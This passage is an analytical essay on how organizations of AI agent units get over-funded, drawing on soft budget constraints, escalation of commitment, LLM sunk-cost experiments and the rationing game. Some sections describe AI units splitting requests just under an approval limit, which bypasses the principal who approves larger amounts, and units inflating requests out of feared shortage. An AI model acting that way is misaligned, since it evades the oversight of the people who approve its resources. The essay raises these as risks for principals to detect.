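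Records are useful only if the principal has time to read them. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour to read, so a principal who did nothing else could read sixteen such logs in an eight-hour day. Summaries would speed this up, but the principal would need to check some of them against the full logs. Adding units leaves less time to review each one unless the organization also adds reviewers. If the twenty units became forty, the principal would have twelve minutes a day for each.

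## Can the approver refuse a unit it depends on?

An approver with time to study every request may still grant one that is too large, because refusing it would do more damage than granting it. Romer and Rosenthal's approver was in this position when the fallback was bad, but that fallback came from outside. An approver can also create a bad fallback itself, by funding work that is worth nothing until it is finished or by letting other units come to rely on the one that is asking. A unit that foresees this has less reason to stay within its budget. It then has a soft budget constraint, a budget limit that it expects the approver to relax when it overspends.

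### Firms that expected rescue

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" in the late 1970s to explain why state-owned firms in socialist economies cared so little about costs. A private firm must eventually cover its spending from its earnings, because lenders give up on a borrower that never repays. Kornai (1986) argues in *The Soft Budget Constraint* that the link between spending and earnings loosens when another institution, typically a paternalistic state, will pay for the excess. The constraint is softer when the firm thinks this help is more likely.

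Softness is therefore an expectation, and one rescue may not change it much. Kornai and Matits (1984), in *Softness of the Budget Constraint*, describe it as a pattern of behavior that grows out of long, shared experience. They list four kinds of help: subsidies, tax exemptions, loans that nobody insists on collecting, and price rises that the state approves so that customers bear the cost. The approver of an AI unit can offer close equivalents by granting more hours, waiving an internal charge, letting the unit borrow against next month's hours, or letting it charge other units more for its services.

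*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, a 2003 research survey by Kornai, Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland, extends the idea to any organization with a budget limit and a supporter who might rescue it, such as a hospital backed by a government. The supporter may step in because it already has money in the organization or fears that the collapse would spread. Politicians may want to avoid unemployment, and officials may want to hide a failure on their watch. AI units don't vote or lose their livelihoods, so the political motive mostly disappears, but the other motives could all apply.

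### Why an approver pays for a losing project

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed how rescues can happen without politics, even if the approver cares only about profit. In their model, a quick project finishes on its first installment and a slow one needs a second. The proposer knows which kind a project is, but the approver finds out only after paying the first installment.

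For example, a quick project costs $10 and returns $15. A slow one costs $10, then needs another $10, and returns $14.

| What happens to the slow project | Total cost | Return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit never proposes it | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The approver refuses the second $10 | $10 | $0 | −$10 |
| The approver pays the second $10 | $20 | $14 | −$6 |

Once the first $10 is spent, refusing the second would give up a $4 gain, so the approver pays and the organization loses $6 overall. This differs from the sunk-cost fallacy because an approver who ignores the first $10 still pays the second.

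The approver would do better to rule out a second installment in advance. If the unit believed this, and an abandoned project left it worse off than no project at all, it wouldn't propose the slow project. But the rule isn't credible, since both sides will want to break it when the time comes. Threats of punishment have the same weakness, and Dewatripont and Maskin note that jail may not deter the person behind a bad project if no one else can finish it. A threat to shut down an AI unit is just as weak while only that unit can complete the work.

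The problem gets worse if the approver also cares about the unit's interests. Suppose finishing the slow project costs $10 and returns only $8. An approver that counted only money would stop the project, but one that also counted the $3 that finishing is worth to the unit would fund it, because the total benefit would be $11. A manager agent might reason this way if it models itself on a helpful friend, as Anthropic suspected its shop agents did.

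The model does assume that the unit knows its project is slow. An honest AI unit may have no idea, and then a strict rule can do harm. If 80 percent of projects are quick, the average result per project is as follows:

| | Approver pays the second $10 | Approver always refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Units know which projects are slow | $2.80 | $4.00 |
| Units don't know | $2.80 | $2.00 |

In the top row, a strict rule keeps slow projects from starting. In the bottom row, it deters nothing, and each slow project costs the organization $10 instead of $6. A principal should therefore find out how well its units can predict their own costs before it forbids second installments. It could ask each unit at the start for the full cost to completion and compare the estimate with the actual cost. If the estimates prove informative, the principal could reject slow projects at the outset and would rarely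 need a threat.

### Splitting the money between two funders

Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to make rescue difficult. The first funder has only enough money for the first installment, so a slow project must get the second installment from another funder, who can't see how well the first funder has supervised the work.

Suppose close supervision costs $6 and ensures that the slow project returns $20, for the same net $14 as before. Without supervision, the project has a 45 percent chance of returning $20 and otherwise returns nothing, for an average of $9. A single funder supervises and pays the second $10, because $14 is more than $10.

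With two funders, the second will want at least its $10 back, which leaves the first with at most $10 of the return.

| First funder's choice | Average share of the return | Cost of supervision | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise | $10.00 | $6.00 | $4.00 |
| Don't supervise | $4.50 | $0 | $4.50 |

The first funder now does better by not supervising. The second funder expects this and refuses to lend $10, because an unsupervised project returns only $9 on average. The project would stop halfway, so nobody proposes it. Splitting the money works here because it makes the rescue less profitable. A simpler reason it might work is that two funders find it harder than one to agree on new terms.

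The drawback of small funders is that they also discourage good slow projects. In an extended version of the model, capable people can choose between a quick project with a moderate profit and a slow one with a large profit. When funders are small, these people tend to choose the quick project because they can't count on money for the slow one's second stage. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this might help explain why American and British companies seemed more focused on short-term results than German and Japanese ones.

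An organization of AI units could copy the arrangement by giving each manager agent a fixed pool of hours and sending any overrun to a different manager. But if the second manager can read complete logs of the first one's supervision, it loses the ignorance that made it refuse. And unless the principal gives up the power to move hours between pools, there is in effect only one funder.

Dewatripont and Maskin also observe that a central authority tends to rescue projects because it always has money available. The hard cap discussed earlier has a similar problem, because the principal can also use its shared reserve for bad weeks to rescue projects. Without that reserve, the principal couldn't rescue a slow project, but it also couldn't help a unit whose test had crashed.

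### Evidence from firms and local governments

Kornai and Matits examined the accounts of all Hungarian state-owned firms from 1975 to 1980. They estimated what each firm's profit would have been without taxes and subsidies, and compared this with its profit after the state redistributed the money.

| 1980 | Before redistribution | After redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Firms making a loss | 24.02% | 0.18% |
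| Firms with profits above 30% of assets | 168 | 8 |

Of the 1,636 firms, about 390 made a loss before redistribution and about three did afterward. The correlation between profitability before and after redistribution was only 0.22, and in industry it was roughly zero. Over five years, 6.5 percent of firms closed or merged, although more than 20 percent made permanent losses before redistribution. The firms that closed or merged weren't usually the weakest. In light industry in 1978, firms about to close or merge had an average profitability of 21 percent, compared with 9 percent for the survivors.

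Havasi (1984), a party official, conceded in *Development of Economic Control* that much of the tax taken from successful firms went to keep unprofitable ones in business. Taking hours from thrifty AI units to cover other units' overruns would similarly weaken the reward for thrift.

These figures are a limited measure of waste. The state controlled many prices, so a firm could make a loss because its prices were set too low, and Kornai and Matits don't treat profit before redistribution as a measure of efficiency. Their figures also show that the state rescued firms, but not that firms spent more because they expected to be rescued.

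Swedish local governments provide better evidence on that point. Pettersson-Lidbom (2010), in *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, used 1,408 discretionary payments that the central government made to them between 1979 and 1992. On average, a local government increased its debt by more than 20 percent when it went from a hard to a soft budget constraint. The exact figure depends on how well the method infers expectations of a bailout, which can't be observed directly. But these governments provided public services and answered to voters, and they still appear to have borrowed more when they thought someone else might pay.

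According to Maskin (1996), soft budgets were widespread in the centralized economies of Eastern Europe and much less common in the West. This fits the theory about multiple funders, though the two groups of countries differed in many other ways.

Governments can also harden budgets that have been soft. Starting in 2007, Italy's central government imposed recovery plans on regions with large deficits, which had to balance their budgets while still providing the health services the constitution guarantees. Bordignon, Coretti and colleagues (2020), in *Hardening subnational budget constraints via administrative subordination*, found that the plans were effective at eliminating deficits, with no significant effect on people's health or use of health care. They concluded that efficiency had probably improved. But Lazio, Molise and Calabria still had deficits about a decade later.

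Italy's central government took control away from the regions that had overspent but kept the services running, so it did not have to threaten to close hospitals. A principal can likewise keep funding an AI unit's service while another agent takes over the unit's budget.

Sweden has also attached conditions to a rescue. *Assist or desist* describes a program in which 36 financially troubled municipalities had to cut their costs and balance their budgets before they received a grant. Under a similar rule, an AI unit would have to release its unused hours before it could draw on the reserve. The rule would make overspending less attractive, provided the service can keep running while the unit complies.

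### What makes a unit hard to refuse

Some units have more power over an approver than others. *Externalities and Bailouts* (Wildasin 1997) models local governments whose services also benefit people elsewhere. If a local government provides too little, the central government may step in and pay. In the paper's simulations, larger localities could more easily obtain a bailout that left them better off. An AI unit's power over its approver probably depends more on how many other units rely on it than on its size.

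Suppose one of the twenty units runs a testing service for the other nineteen. It has run out of hours, and the service really needs 20 more this week. If the service stops, each of the others loses ten hours of work, or 190 in total. An approver who can't replace the unit will grant anything up to 190 hours. If the approver can replace it, the limit is the number of hours it takes to set up the replacement, plus the 20 hours the replacement would also need.

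| Hours to set up a replacement | Most the approver will grant | Excess over the 20 hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 100 | 120 | 100 |
| No replacement possible | 190 | 170 |

Up to the limit of 190, the excess the unit can get equals the number of hours needed to replace it. An honest unit won't exploit this deliberately. But if it asks for 50 hours out of caution, an approver who would need 60 to replace it has no good reason to dispute the excess.

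A unit may be hard to replace because of what it has learned, such as which supplier delivers late or why an earlier version of a program failed. A new unit can read whatever is in files, but some of this information may exist only in the old unit's current context window or in unwritten arrangements with other units. An approver may also overestimate how much useful information a long-serving unit has. The agent at Andon's café seems to have lost track of its own napkin orders, so a replacement with access to the receipts might have had better information.

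The manager agent may have its own reasons not to refuse. Guriev (2018), in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, argues that officials who supervise failing state firms prefer to keep them going and hope for a recovery, because privatizing them would mean recognizing the loss and admitting failure. An AI manager has no career to protect, but it could behave similarly if the principal judges it by how many of its projects fail. The principal could have a different manager agent decide on the second installment, or judge managers by the total resources their projects use.

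### Replacing, copying and pausing AI units

Refusing an AI unit should still be easier than refusing a hospital. A government that closes a hospital has to find places for the patients and jobs for the staff, and it can't easily reverse the decision. An organization can save an AI unit's files, stop it, and restart it later. It can also prepare a second copy in advance, which is hardly possible with a ministry.

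These advantages reduce the power a unit gets from being hard to replace, but they don't solve the problem in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. There, the second $10 pays for finishing the work, so a replacement would need it too. A copy of the same AI model will probably make the same estimate and ask for the same buffer. Pausing a slow project gives the principal time to look for a cheaper way to finish it, but if there isn't one, paying is still better than refusing. Pausing the testing service would also stop the other nineteen units from doing part of their work.

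No company seems to have reported in 2025 or 2026 that it wanted to cut off an AI agent but couldn't. The closest cases involve employees who rely on AI tools. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, describes a company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month. The article also quotes an unnamed technology executive who expected that reconciling such costs with companies' enthusiasm for AI would be "an absolute nightmare". Many companies did impose limits. Constantin reports that Amazon stopped ranking its employees by how many tokens they used. In these cases managers restricted people's use of AI, which is different from refusing an agent that runs a service everyone needs.

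Some evidence suggests that companies can substitute one model for another. *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) reports that AT&T cut the cost of advanced AI tasks by up to 56 percent by sending queries to cheaper models. AT&T wants open-source models to handle 60 to 70 percent of the work, up from 40 percent. Andon went further and replaced the model that ran its whole café, but the café is so quiet that this isn't a demanding test.

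Sometimes the supplier makes the decision. TechRadar's *Tokenmaxxing* mentions that security concerns led to the suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. If all of an organization's units run on one model, spare copies don't help when that model becomes unavailable. All the units would need replacing at the same time, which could be much more expensive than replacing one.

Before any crisis, a principal could test how replaceable each unit is by regularly stopping it for an hour and having a standby continue from its files, preferably on a different model. The hours the standby needs to catch up are a direct estimate of the replacement cost in the table above. If the standby can't catch up, the principal learns which knowledge is missing from the files while the original unit is still there to write it down.

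## Do piecemeal approvals commit the approver to more?

An approver who could easily replace a unit may still overpay it if it asks in installments. Suppose a unit proposes a tool that would be worth $10,000 to the organization. The approver would refuse a request for $12,000, but the unit asks for only $2,000, which it believes will be enough. The money runs out before the tool is ready, so the unit asks for another $2,000 to finish it. After six such requests, the approver has paid $12,000.

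The approver never compared the total cost of $12,000 with the project's value of $10,000. Each time, the approver chose between stopping with nothing to show for the money and paying $2,000 for something worth $10,000. As with Kahn's railway passengers, nobody decided on the total. Paying could still have been reasonable, since it can make sense to keep funding a project that was a mistake to start. But by the sixth request the unit had been wrong five times, which was a good reason to doubt its estimate.

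People may also keep funding a failing project because of what they have already put into it, which is called escalation of commitment. Refusing the next request would mean admitting that the earlier payments were wasted. Unlike a sensible refinancer, an approver who escalates will pay even when the next installment will probably cost more than it brings in.

### Staw's experiment

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, gave business students the role of a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research and development. Others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. All then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

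Students who had chosen a division themselves and then saw it decline gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three conditions, the average was between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Bad results therefore increased spending mainly when the students had made the original choice.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles, 2012) pooled the research that followed and found that people tended to escalate their commitment more when they were responsible for the first decision and when they had already spent money on the project. But pooling can't correct for unpublished studies, and attempts to repeat the original experiment have often failed.

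Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition in which Staw had found the most escalation and found none. Their participants either cut the failing division's share or gave both divisions similar amounts. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 people, who invested more in the more promising projects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, partly supported the original finding.

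The effect in people is probably real, but weaker and less dependable than its reputation suggests. It may arise partly from biased reading of the evidence. In two experiments by Schultze (2012), people who had started a course of action judged later information as more favorable to reinvesting, and this bias accounted for part of the escalation. If approvers read progress reports the same way, sending them more reports won't necessarily help.

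### A nuclear plant on Long Island

In 1965 the Long Island Lighting Company set out to build a nuclear power plant for about $70 million and open it in 1973. According to *Vicarious entrapment*, a study of how people take on other people's failing projects, the company continued despite cost overruns and regulatory setbacks until it had spent over $6 billion. The plant never operated commercially. The final cost was more than 85 times the estimate, while US consumer prices rose about fourfold in the 25 years after 1965.

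The company probably would not have approved a $6 billion plant at the start. But we can't tell from the figures how much of the spending came from escalation of commitment and how much was sensible refinancing. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people write more often about projects that ended in disaster than about those where persistence worked.

### Requests just below the limit

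Requesting resources in installments can also bypass the person who is supposed to approve the total. Suppose a manager agent may approve up to $500 alone and has to send anything larger to the principal. A unit that needs $2,000 can get it from the manager with four requests for $500. The unit may not intend to deceive anyone. It may have learned only that small requests get faster answers.

Governments have the same problem when they buy goods and services. Many require open competition only for contracts above a certain value. If officials ignored the limit, contract values would be spread smoothly across it, so a cluster just below suggests that some officials adjust the values. Palguta and Pertold's *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017) reports such clusters in the Czech Republic after a reform let officials choose which firms to invite if a contract's expected value was below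 new limits. Contracts just under the limits were also more likely to go to firms with anonymous owners.

Contracts can cluster just under the limit without anyone having split them. An official may have understated a contract's value or bought slightly less to stay under the limit, and buying less at least saves money. In an organization of AI units, an auditor could distinguish splitting from these other causes by checking whether a request for $490 is soon followed by another for the same purpose.

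The running count of small requests suggested earlier should cover everything a unit requests for one purpose, so that the manager agent can catch splitting as it happens. But if the unit decides what counts as one purpose, it can still split a job by naming the parts differently. The manager agent should therefore group requests itself, for example by supplier or by the task they support.

### Language models as investors

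Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave versions of the investment task to OpenAI's model o4-mini in 6,500 trials. The first 2,000 followed the original design. In half of these, the model chose the first division itself, and in the other half it took over from a predecessor who had chosen it. The table shows how much of the next $20 million the model gave to the division that had received the first investment.

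| Who made the first investment | Division then did well | Division then did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

The model moved money away from failing divisions. It gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen than to one it had inherited, the reverse of what Staw found in people. When the model had chosen the division, the prompt also warned it that its job depended on sound judgment, which may have made it more cautious.

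In another 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment. When the vice president wanted to put more money into a failing division, the model never agreed. But it supported only 12.6 percent of plans to move money out of one, so it may have objected for some other reason.

In the next 500 trials, two copies of the model were responsible for an investment that had gone badly, and they exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. Barkett and colleagues counted 46.2 percent of the decisions as escalation when one copy was a vice president with the final say and the other an assistant, compared with 99.2 percent (249 of 251) when the two were equals.

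This result suggests that a committee of manager agents may not stop failing projects, but the reported numbers are inconsistent. The study reports that Consumer Products received an average of 46 percent of the money in the first arrangement and 99.2 percent in the second, but only 49 percent overall. The two groups were nearly equal in size, so the overall average should be about 73 percent. Until someone repeats the experiment, the 99.2 percent figure is a reason to test committees of AI approvers before relying on them.

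In the last 2,000 trials, the prompt described a vice president who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. This person was going through a divorce, had a child's college tuition to pay, and owned stock options tied to the division. On average, the model gave the division 69 percent of a $50 million budget, and it gave at least 60 percent in more than 97 percent of trials. These trials had no comparison version without the pressures, and the stock options gave the vice president a selfish reason to favor the division. An organization can easily avoid this risk by not giving its manager agents such biographies.

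### Tests on other models

A model may behave well in a famous experiment because the experiment was described in its training data. Barkett and colleagues kept the original names of the divisions, and some of their prompts kept the date of 1967. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tried to reduce this problem by testing OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B on textbook and newly invented versions of such tasks. Only half the prompts named the experiment. The model showed no sunk-cost effect under any of these conditions, meaning that money already spent didn't make it more likely to continue. In the human studies Bose uses for comparison, past spending raises the share of people who continue by about 35 percentage points.

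Other tests have found more persistence. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 older models for 30 biases, including sunk cost, and found each bias in at least some of them. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a fishing game that measures how long players stick with a goal they would do better to abandon. GPT-5 persisted more than people did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much.

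*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested newer models on a search for information. A typical question asked which organization the curator of a fictional event had founded. One chain of four documents led to the answer, while another led nowhere. To see whether an agent would switch to the productive route, the researchers filled its record with ten searches along the dead end before it started. Other agents got an equally long record of irrelevant searches.

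| Model | Agents that switched: drop caused by the dead-end record |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 points |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 points |

Eight of the nine models in this comparison switched less often after the dead-end record. Qwen3-Next switched every time with no record, 87 percent of the time with the irrelevant record, and only 23.5 percent of the time with the dead-end record. Even with the dead-end record, most other models switched in most cases. The agents were spending searches rather than a budget, so these percentages can't predict how a manager agent would treat a failing project. But they show that a record of failed work can keep even recent models on the wrong path.

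### An approver with no memory

An AI approver may lack some of the motives people have for escalating a commitment. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, tested 3,888 people and found that people place more trust in those who stick with a failing course. A manager agent that starts each decision in a new conversation has no such reputation to protect and no earlier choice to defend.

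A model sticks to its past choices only if they are in its context. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told a model to choose secretly from ten options. When the choice wasn't recorded anywhere, the model's later answers were spread across all ten. When the researchers wrote one of its own answers into the conversation, it stayed with that answer about 99 percent of the time.

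An approver with no record of its earlier grants can't take pride in them, but it also can't count them. Suppose a finished job is worth $5,000 and the unit asks for $1,000 at a time. Four in five jobs are feasible, and each installment has a 50% chance of finishing a feasible job. The other one in five is impossible. Neither the unit nor the approver can tell in advance which jobs are feasible, but each failed installment makes it more likely that the job is impossible.

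| Installments already spent | Chance that the next one finishes the job | Average return on the next $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | $2,000 |
| 1 | 33% | $1,667 |
| 2 | 25% | $1,250 |
| 3 | 17% | $833 |
| 4 | 10% | $500 |

An approver who knows the history should refuse the fourth installment, because it returns less than it costs. An approver with no memory treats every installment as the first, so it always approves. A person whose commitment has escalated may approve the fourth installment despite knowing that the odds have fallen, and the organization then loses the same amount as it would with the approver who has no memory.

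| Most installments the approver will pay for | Average result per job |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 gain |
| 3 | $1,500 gain |
| 12 | About zero |
| 52 | $8,000 loss |

If the unit asks once a week, an approver with no memory pays for up to 52 installments in a year, and each request would be reasonable on its own. Most jobs finish after one or two installments, but the impossible ones cost $52,000 each, which turns an average gain of $1,500 into a loss of $8,000.

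### Bringing in a new reviewer

The usual advice for human organizations is to have someone other than the original approver decide whether a project continues. Dunegan tested this in a working organization and found that it helped under some conditions. A new decision-maker can't remove escalation entirely, because people sometimes escalate without having made the first decision. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) found, in a study of 257 students, that responsibility adds to escalation but isn't necessary for it. *Vicarious entrapment* found in experiments that people put more money into a predecessor's failing program when they felt psychologically connected to that person.

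The evidence on AI approvers conflicts. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models about the latitudes of cities, then let them reconsider, often after advice presented as coming from another model. Google's Gemma 3 changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5 percent when that answer was hidden. The difference disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to another model. This suggests that a new reviewer would be more likely to reverse a decision than the reviewer who made it.

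But Xiao and Yu found no such benefit in newer models. They told some agents that a piece of dead-end work was their own and told others that the same work was a previous assistant's, and they detected no difference in how often any model switched. The two results may differ because of the tasks. An old answer to a question about latitude contains no argument, while a list of past searches suggests names and terms to search for next, so a new reviewer can follow the same path without any attachment to it.

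Using a new copy of a manager agent for each request, which earlier seemed an easy precaution against favoritism, therefore has a serious drawback here. A copy that sees the whole file may be swayed by the old reasoning, but if the copies see none of it, they approve up to 52 installments. A compromise is to show each copy the amounts already paid and the current evidence of progress, but not the arguments for the earlier approvals.

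### Setting a stopping rule in advance

In the example, the best rule is to stop after three installments. It ends 30 percent of jobs unfinished, and a third of those were feasible, so someone who looks back could find good projects that the rule stopped. It still earns more on average than any looser rule. It is also easier to keep than a ban on refinancing slow but profitable projects, which the approver gains by breaking. The fourth installment costs $1,000 and returns $833, so an approver who sees those figures has no reason to make an exception.

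Simply warning the approver about bias may be worse than doing nothing. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added warnings about unreliable mental shortcuts to its prompts. The accuracy of three older models fell by 4.4 percent on a group of judgment tasks that included sunk cost, though the published average doesn't separate sunk cost from the other biases. Xiao and Yu told agents to look for evidence against their leading answer. When a user had suggested a wrong answer, this raised GLM-5's accuracy by about 30 points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by about 10.

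Holding approvers accountable may not help. *Deescalation strategies* (1992) compared several ways to stop people from escalating their commitment, including setting minimum targets in advance and holding people accountable for how they reach decisions. A 2021 replication did not reproduce the effects of accountability.

Software can enforce a numerical rule. The payment system can reject a fourth installment, however persuasive the request, and send the case to the principal. The unit could still restart the count by proposing the same job under another name, so the rule needs the same grouping of requests that prevents splitting. Some jobs become more likely to succeed as they go on. If a unit has converted nine of ten files, a rule that stops it after nine installments wastes almost everything. Such jobs need a rule based on missed milestones instead.

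### Putting the total on every request

A stopping rule and a new reviewer both depend on someone tracking the total, and an agent can ignore figures that are available to it. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), which tests AI agents on managing a company's money, describes two that did. GPT-5.4 analyzed the business only in the first month and did nothing until the cash ran out. Qwen3.5-397B made repeated forecasts but almost never closed the books, and put off raising money until it was nearly too late. These are examples of failure, not average results, but they are a reason to print the total on the request form instead of expecting a manager agent to look it up.

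Nobody seems to have tested whether showing AI approvers a running total of spending makes them refuse more failing projects. It could backfire if a large sum already spent makes them reluctant to stop, as it sometimes does in people. The negative results for gpt-oss-120B and for o4-mini working alone suggest that this risk is modest, at least for approvers without an elaborate personal history. An organization could easily check by giving copies of its manager agent the same requests with and without the total and comparing their decisions.

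The approver also needs something to compare the total with, because a job that has cost $3,000 so far could be nearly finished or hopeless. The form could add the unit's original estimate, which would show that the unit is requesting a fourth $1,000 for a job it expected to cost $1,000 in total. The form could also show how often earlier jobs that had used three installments finished with the fourth. In the example, that figure would be one in six, and the approver could use it even if the unit's explanation for the delay was entirely convincing.

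## Do shared fears of shortage inflate requests?

A unit's original estimate helps an approver only if it states what the unit expected to use. A unit that has lately received only five-sixths of what it asked for has a reason to ask for more than it needs. A request inflated because the requester expects to receive only part of it is called a phantom order. One unit that does this causes little harm. But if many units fear the same shortage, they may all inflate their requests at once, and the approver can no longer tell from the requests how much the organization needs.

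### Separate buffers and a shared reserve

Ordinary prudence can also lead every unit to hold extra hours, and the earlier example can help show how much of that extra is wasteful. The twenty units each need 100 processor-hours in an average week and hold a buffer of 20. Suppose each unit's need has a standard deviation of 10 hours, meaning it typically varies by about that much from week to week. The buffer then covers two standard deviations, and if the variation follows a bell curve, a unit runs short in about one week in 44. The twenty buffers total 400 hours.

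The earlier estimate of 89 hours for a shared reserve assumed that the units' needs were independent. To see what happens when they aren't, let n be the number of units, σ the standard deviation of each unit's need, and ρ the correlation between any two units' needs, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they always rise and fall together. A reserve that covers two standard deviations of the total is

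2σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between units' needs | Shared reserve | Saving compared with separate buffers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 hours | 311 hours |
| 0.1 | 152 hours | 248 hours |
| 0.5 | 290 hours | 110 hours |
| 1 | 400 hours | 0 hours |

Separate buffers are less wasteful when units' needs are correlated. If the same product launch makes all twenty units busy, they need their buffers in the same week, and a shared reserve would have to be nearly as large as the separate buffers combined. An auditor who finds 400 hours in separate buffers should check how correlated the units' needs are before calling it a hoard.

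When units' needs are independent, separate buffers are larger in total than a shared reserve and less effective. With separate buffers, at least one of the twenty units runs short in 37 percent of weeks, usually while most of the others have hours to spare. The shared reserve of 89 hours runs out in about 2 percent of weeks.

Fear of rationing can rise across units at once even when their needs haven't changed. Units that run on the same model and read the same news about chip supplies might all conclude on the same day that hours will soon be scarce. If each then asks for more, their requests can cause the shortage they feared.

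### The rationing game

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, analyze a manufacturer that can't make enough of a product and divides what it has among retailers in proportion to their orders. They call the retailers' response the rationing game.

Suppose an approver has 1,000 hours a week to give out in this way, and ten units need 120 each. If all of them ask for 120, each gets 100. A unit that sees this coming can work out what request x would bring it the full 120, as long as the other nine still ask for 120 each, or 1,080 together:

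1,000 × x / (1,080 + x) = 120

Suppose ten units each request 120 hours from a pool of 1,000 that is divided in proportion to requests. Each gets 100. To get the full 120 while the other requests stay the same, a unit has to ask for about 147. The other nine would then get about 98 hours each, so they have the same reason to ask for more. Once all ten ask for 147, each gets 100 hours again, and a unit that wants 120 has to ask for about 181. Each round multiplies the requests by 1,080/880, or about 1.23.

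| Round | Each unit asks for | Total requested | Each unit gets | Excess over need if the approver buys the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 1,200 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 147 | 1,473 | 100 | 273 |
| 3 | 181 | 1,807 | 100 | 607 |
| 4 | 222 | 2,218 | 100 | 1,018 |
| 5 | 272 | 2,722 | 100 | 1,522 |

No unit can safely stop inflating its request while the others continue. If nine units ask for 147 and the tenth goes back to asking for the 120 it needs, the tenth gets only 83.

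As long as the pool stays at 1,000 hours and all the units inflate their requests equally, the escalation does no direct harm, since each unit still gets 100 hours in the fifth round, as in the first. But the approver can no longer tell from the requests how large the shortage is. In the first round, requests exceeded the pool by 200 hours, which was the true shortage. By the fifth, they exceed it by 1,722. An approver who takes this as the real shortage and buys everything requested ends up with more than twice what the units need.

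The form might prevent some of this if it asked for expected use and the amount requested as separate figures. An honest unit could then enter 120 as its expected use and 147 as its request, and the approver could add up expected use across units before buying anything. A unit willing to inflate its request could also inflate its expected use.

### When the feared shortage doesn't come

The requests in the table grow without limit because the shortage is certain. In Lee and colleagues' model, retailers must order before they know how much the manufacturer can supply. If supply is ample, a retailer receives everything it ordered and has to pay for the surplus, which gives it a reason to limit its order.

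Suppose the ten units think that there is a chance q of a shortage, in which they will share 1,000 hours, and that otherwise the approver will grant every request in full. As before, an hour too few does four times as much harm as an hour too many. If every unit asks for z hours, a unit that asks for one more gains 90/z of an hour in a shortage, and otherwise ends up with one more hour than it can use. The requests settle where the expected gain equals the expected cost:

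4 × q × 90/z = 1 − q, so z = 360 × q/(1 − q)

| Chance of a shortage | Each unit asks for | Total granted if there is no shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 25% or less | 120 | 1,200 |
| 33% | 180 | 1,800 |
| 40% | 240 | 2,400 |
| 50% | 360 | 3,600 |

If the chance of a shortage is below 25 percent, no unit inflates its request. At 50 percent, the units ask for three times what they need, and they get all of it if there is no shortage. The calculation assumes that each unit bears the full cost of its surplus. A unit that bore half the cost would ask for twice as much at the higher risks, and one that bore none would have no reason to limit its request.

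Real units may be less calculating than this. But the table shows that an organization can have its largest surplus when a feared shortage never happens, and that small changes in what the units expect can greatly change the size of that surplus. A principal who can truthfully lower the perceived risk from 40 to 25 percent would halve the requests without refusing any.

### The bullwhip effect and Cisco

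The rationing game is one of four causes Lee and colleagues give for the bullwhip effect, in which orders tend to vary more than sales, with the variation growing at each step from the customer back to the factory. Procter & Gamble, for example, found that distributors' orders for diapers varied more than customer demand could explain. The other causes are ordering in large batches, buying ahead when prices are low, and forecasting from recent demand.

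Forecasting can amplify requests even when nobody expects a shortage. Suppose a unit keeps a stock of a resource, and half of any unusual change in its use carries over into the next week. When its use jumps by 10, it raises its order by 10 to replace what it used, and by a few more because it now expects a busier week. If deliveries are immediate, the paper's formula gives a total rise of 15. If they take three weeks, the rise is about 19, because the unit has to plan for a longer period. A manager agent that sees only this order and reacts the same way would raise its own by about 38.

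When use falls back, orders fall by more than use does, so the bullwhip effect by itself makes an organization's total unstable rather than permanently too large. It produces a lasting hoard only if the organization keeps what it bought at the peak.

Cisco, which makes networking equipment, is the best-known case of a company that bought too much at the peak. Its products were scarce during the technology boom of 2000, and some customers ordered more than they needed or placed the same order with several suppliers. Cisco committed to buying large quantities of components. Then its sales fell about 30 percent in one quarter, and in the spring of 2001 it wrote off roughly $2.25 billion of excess inventory.

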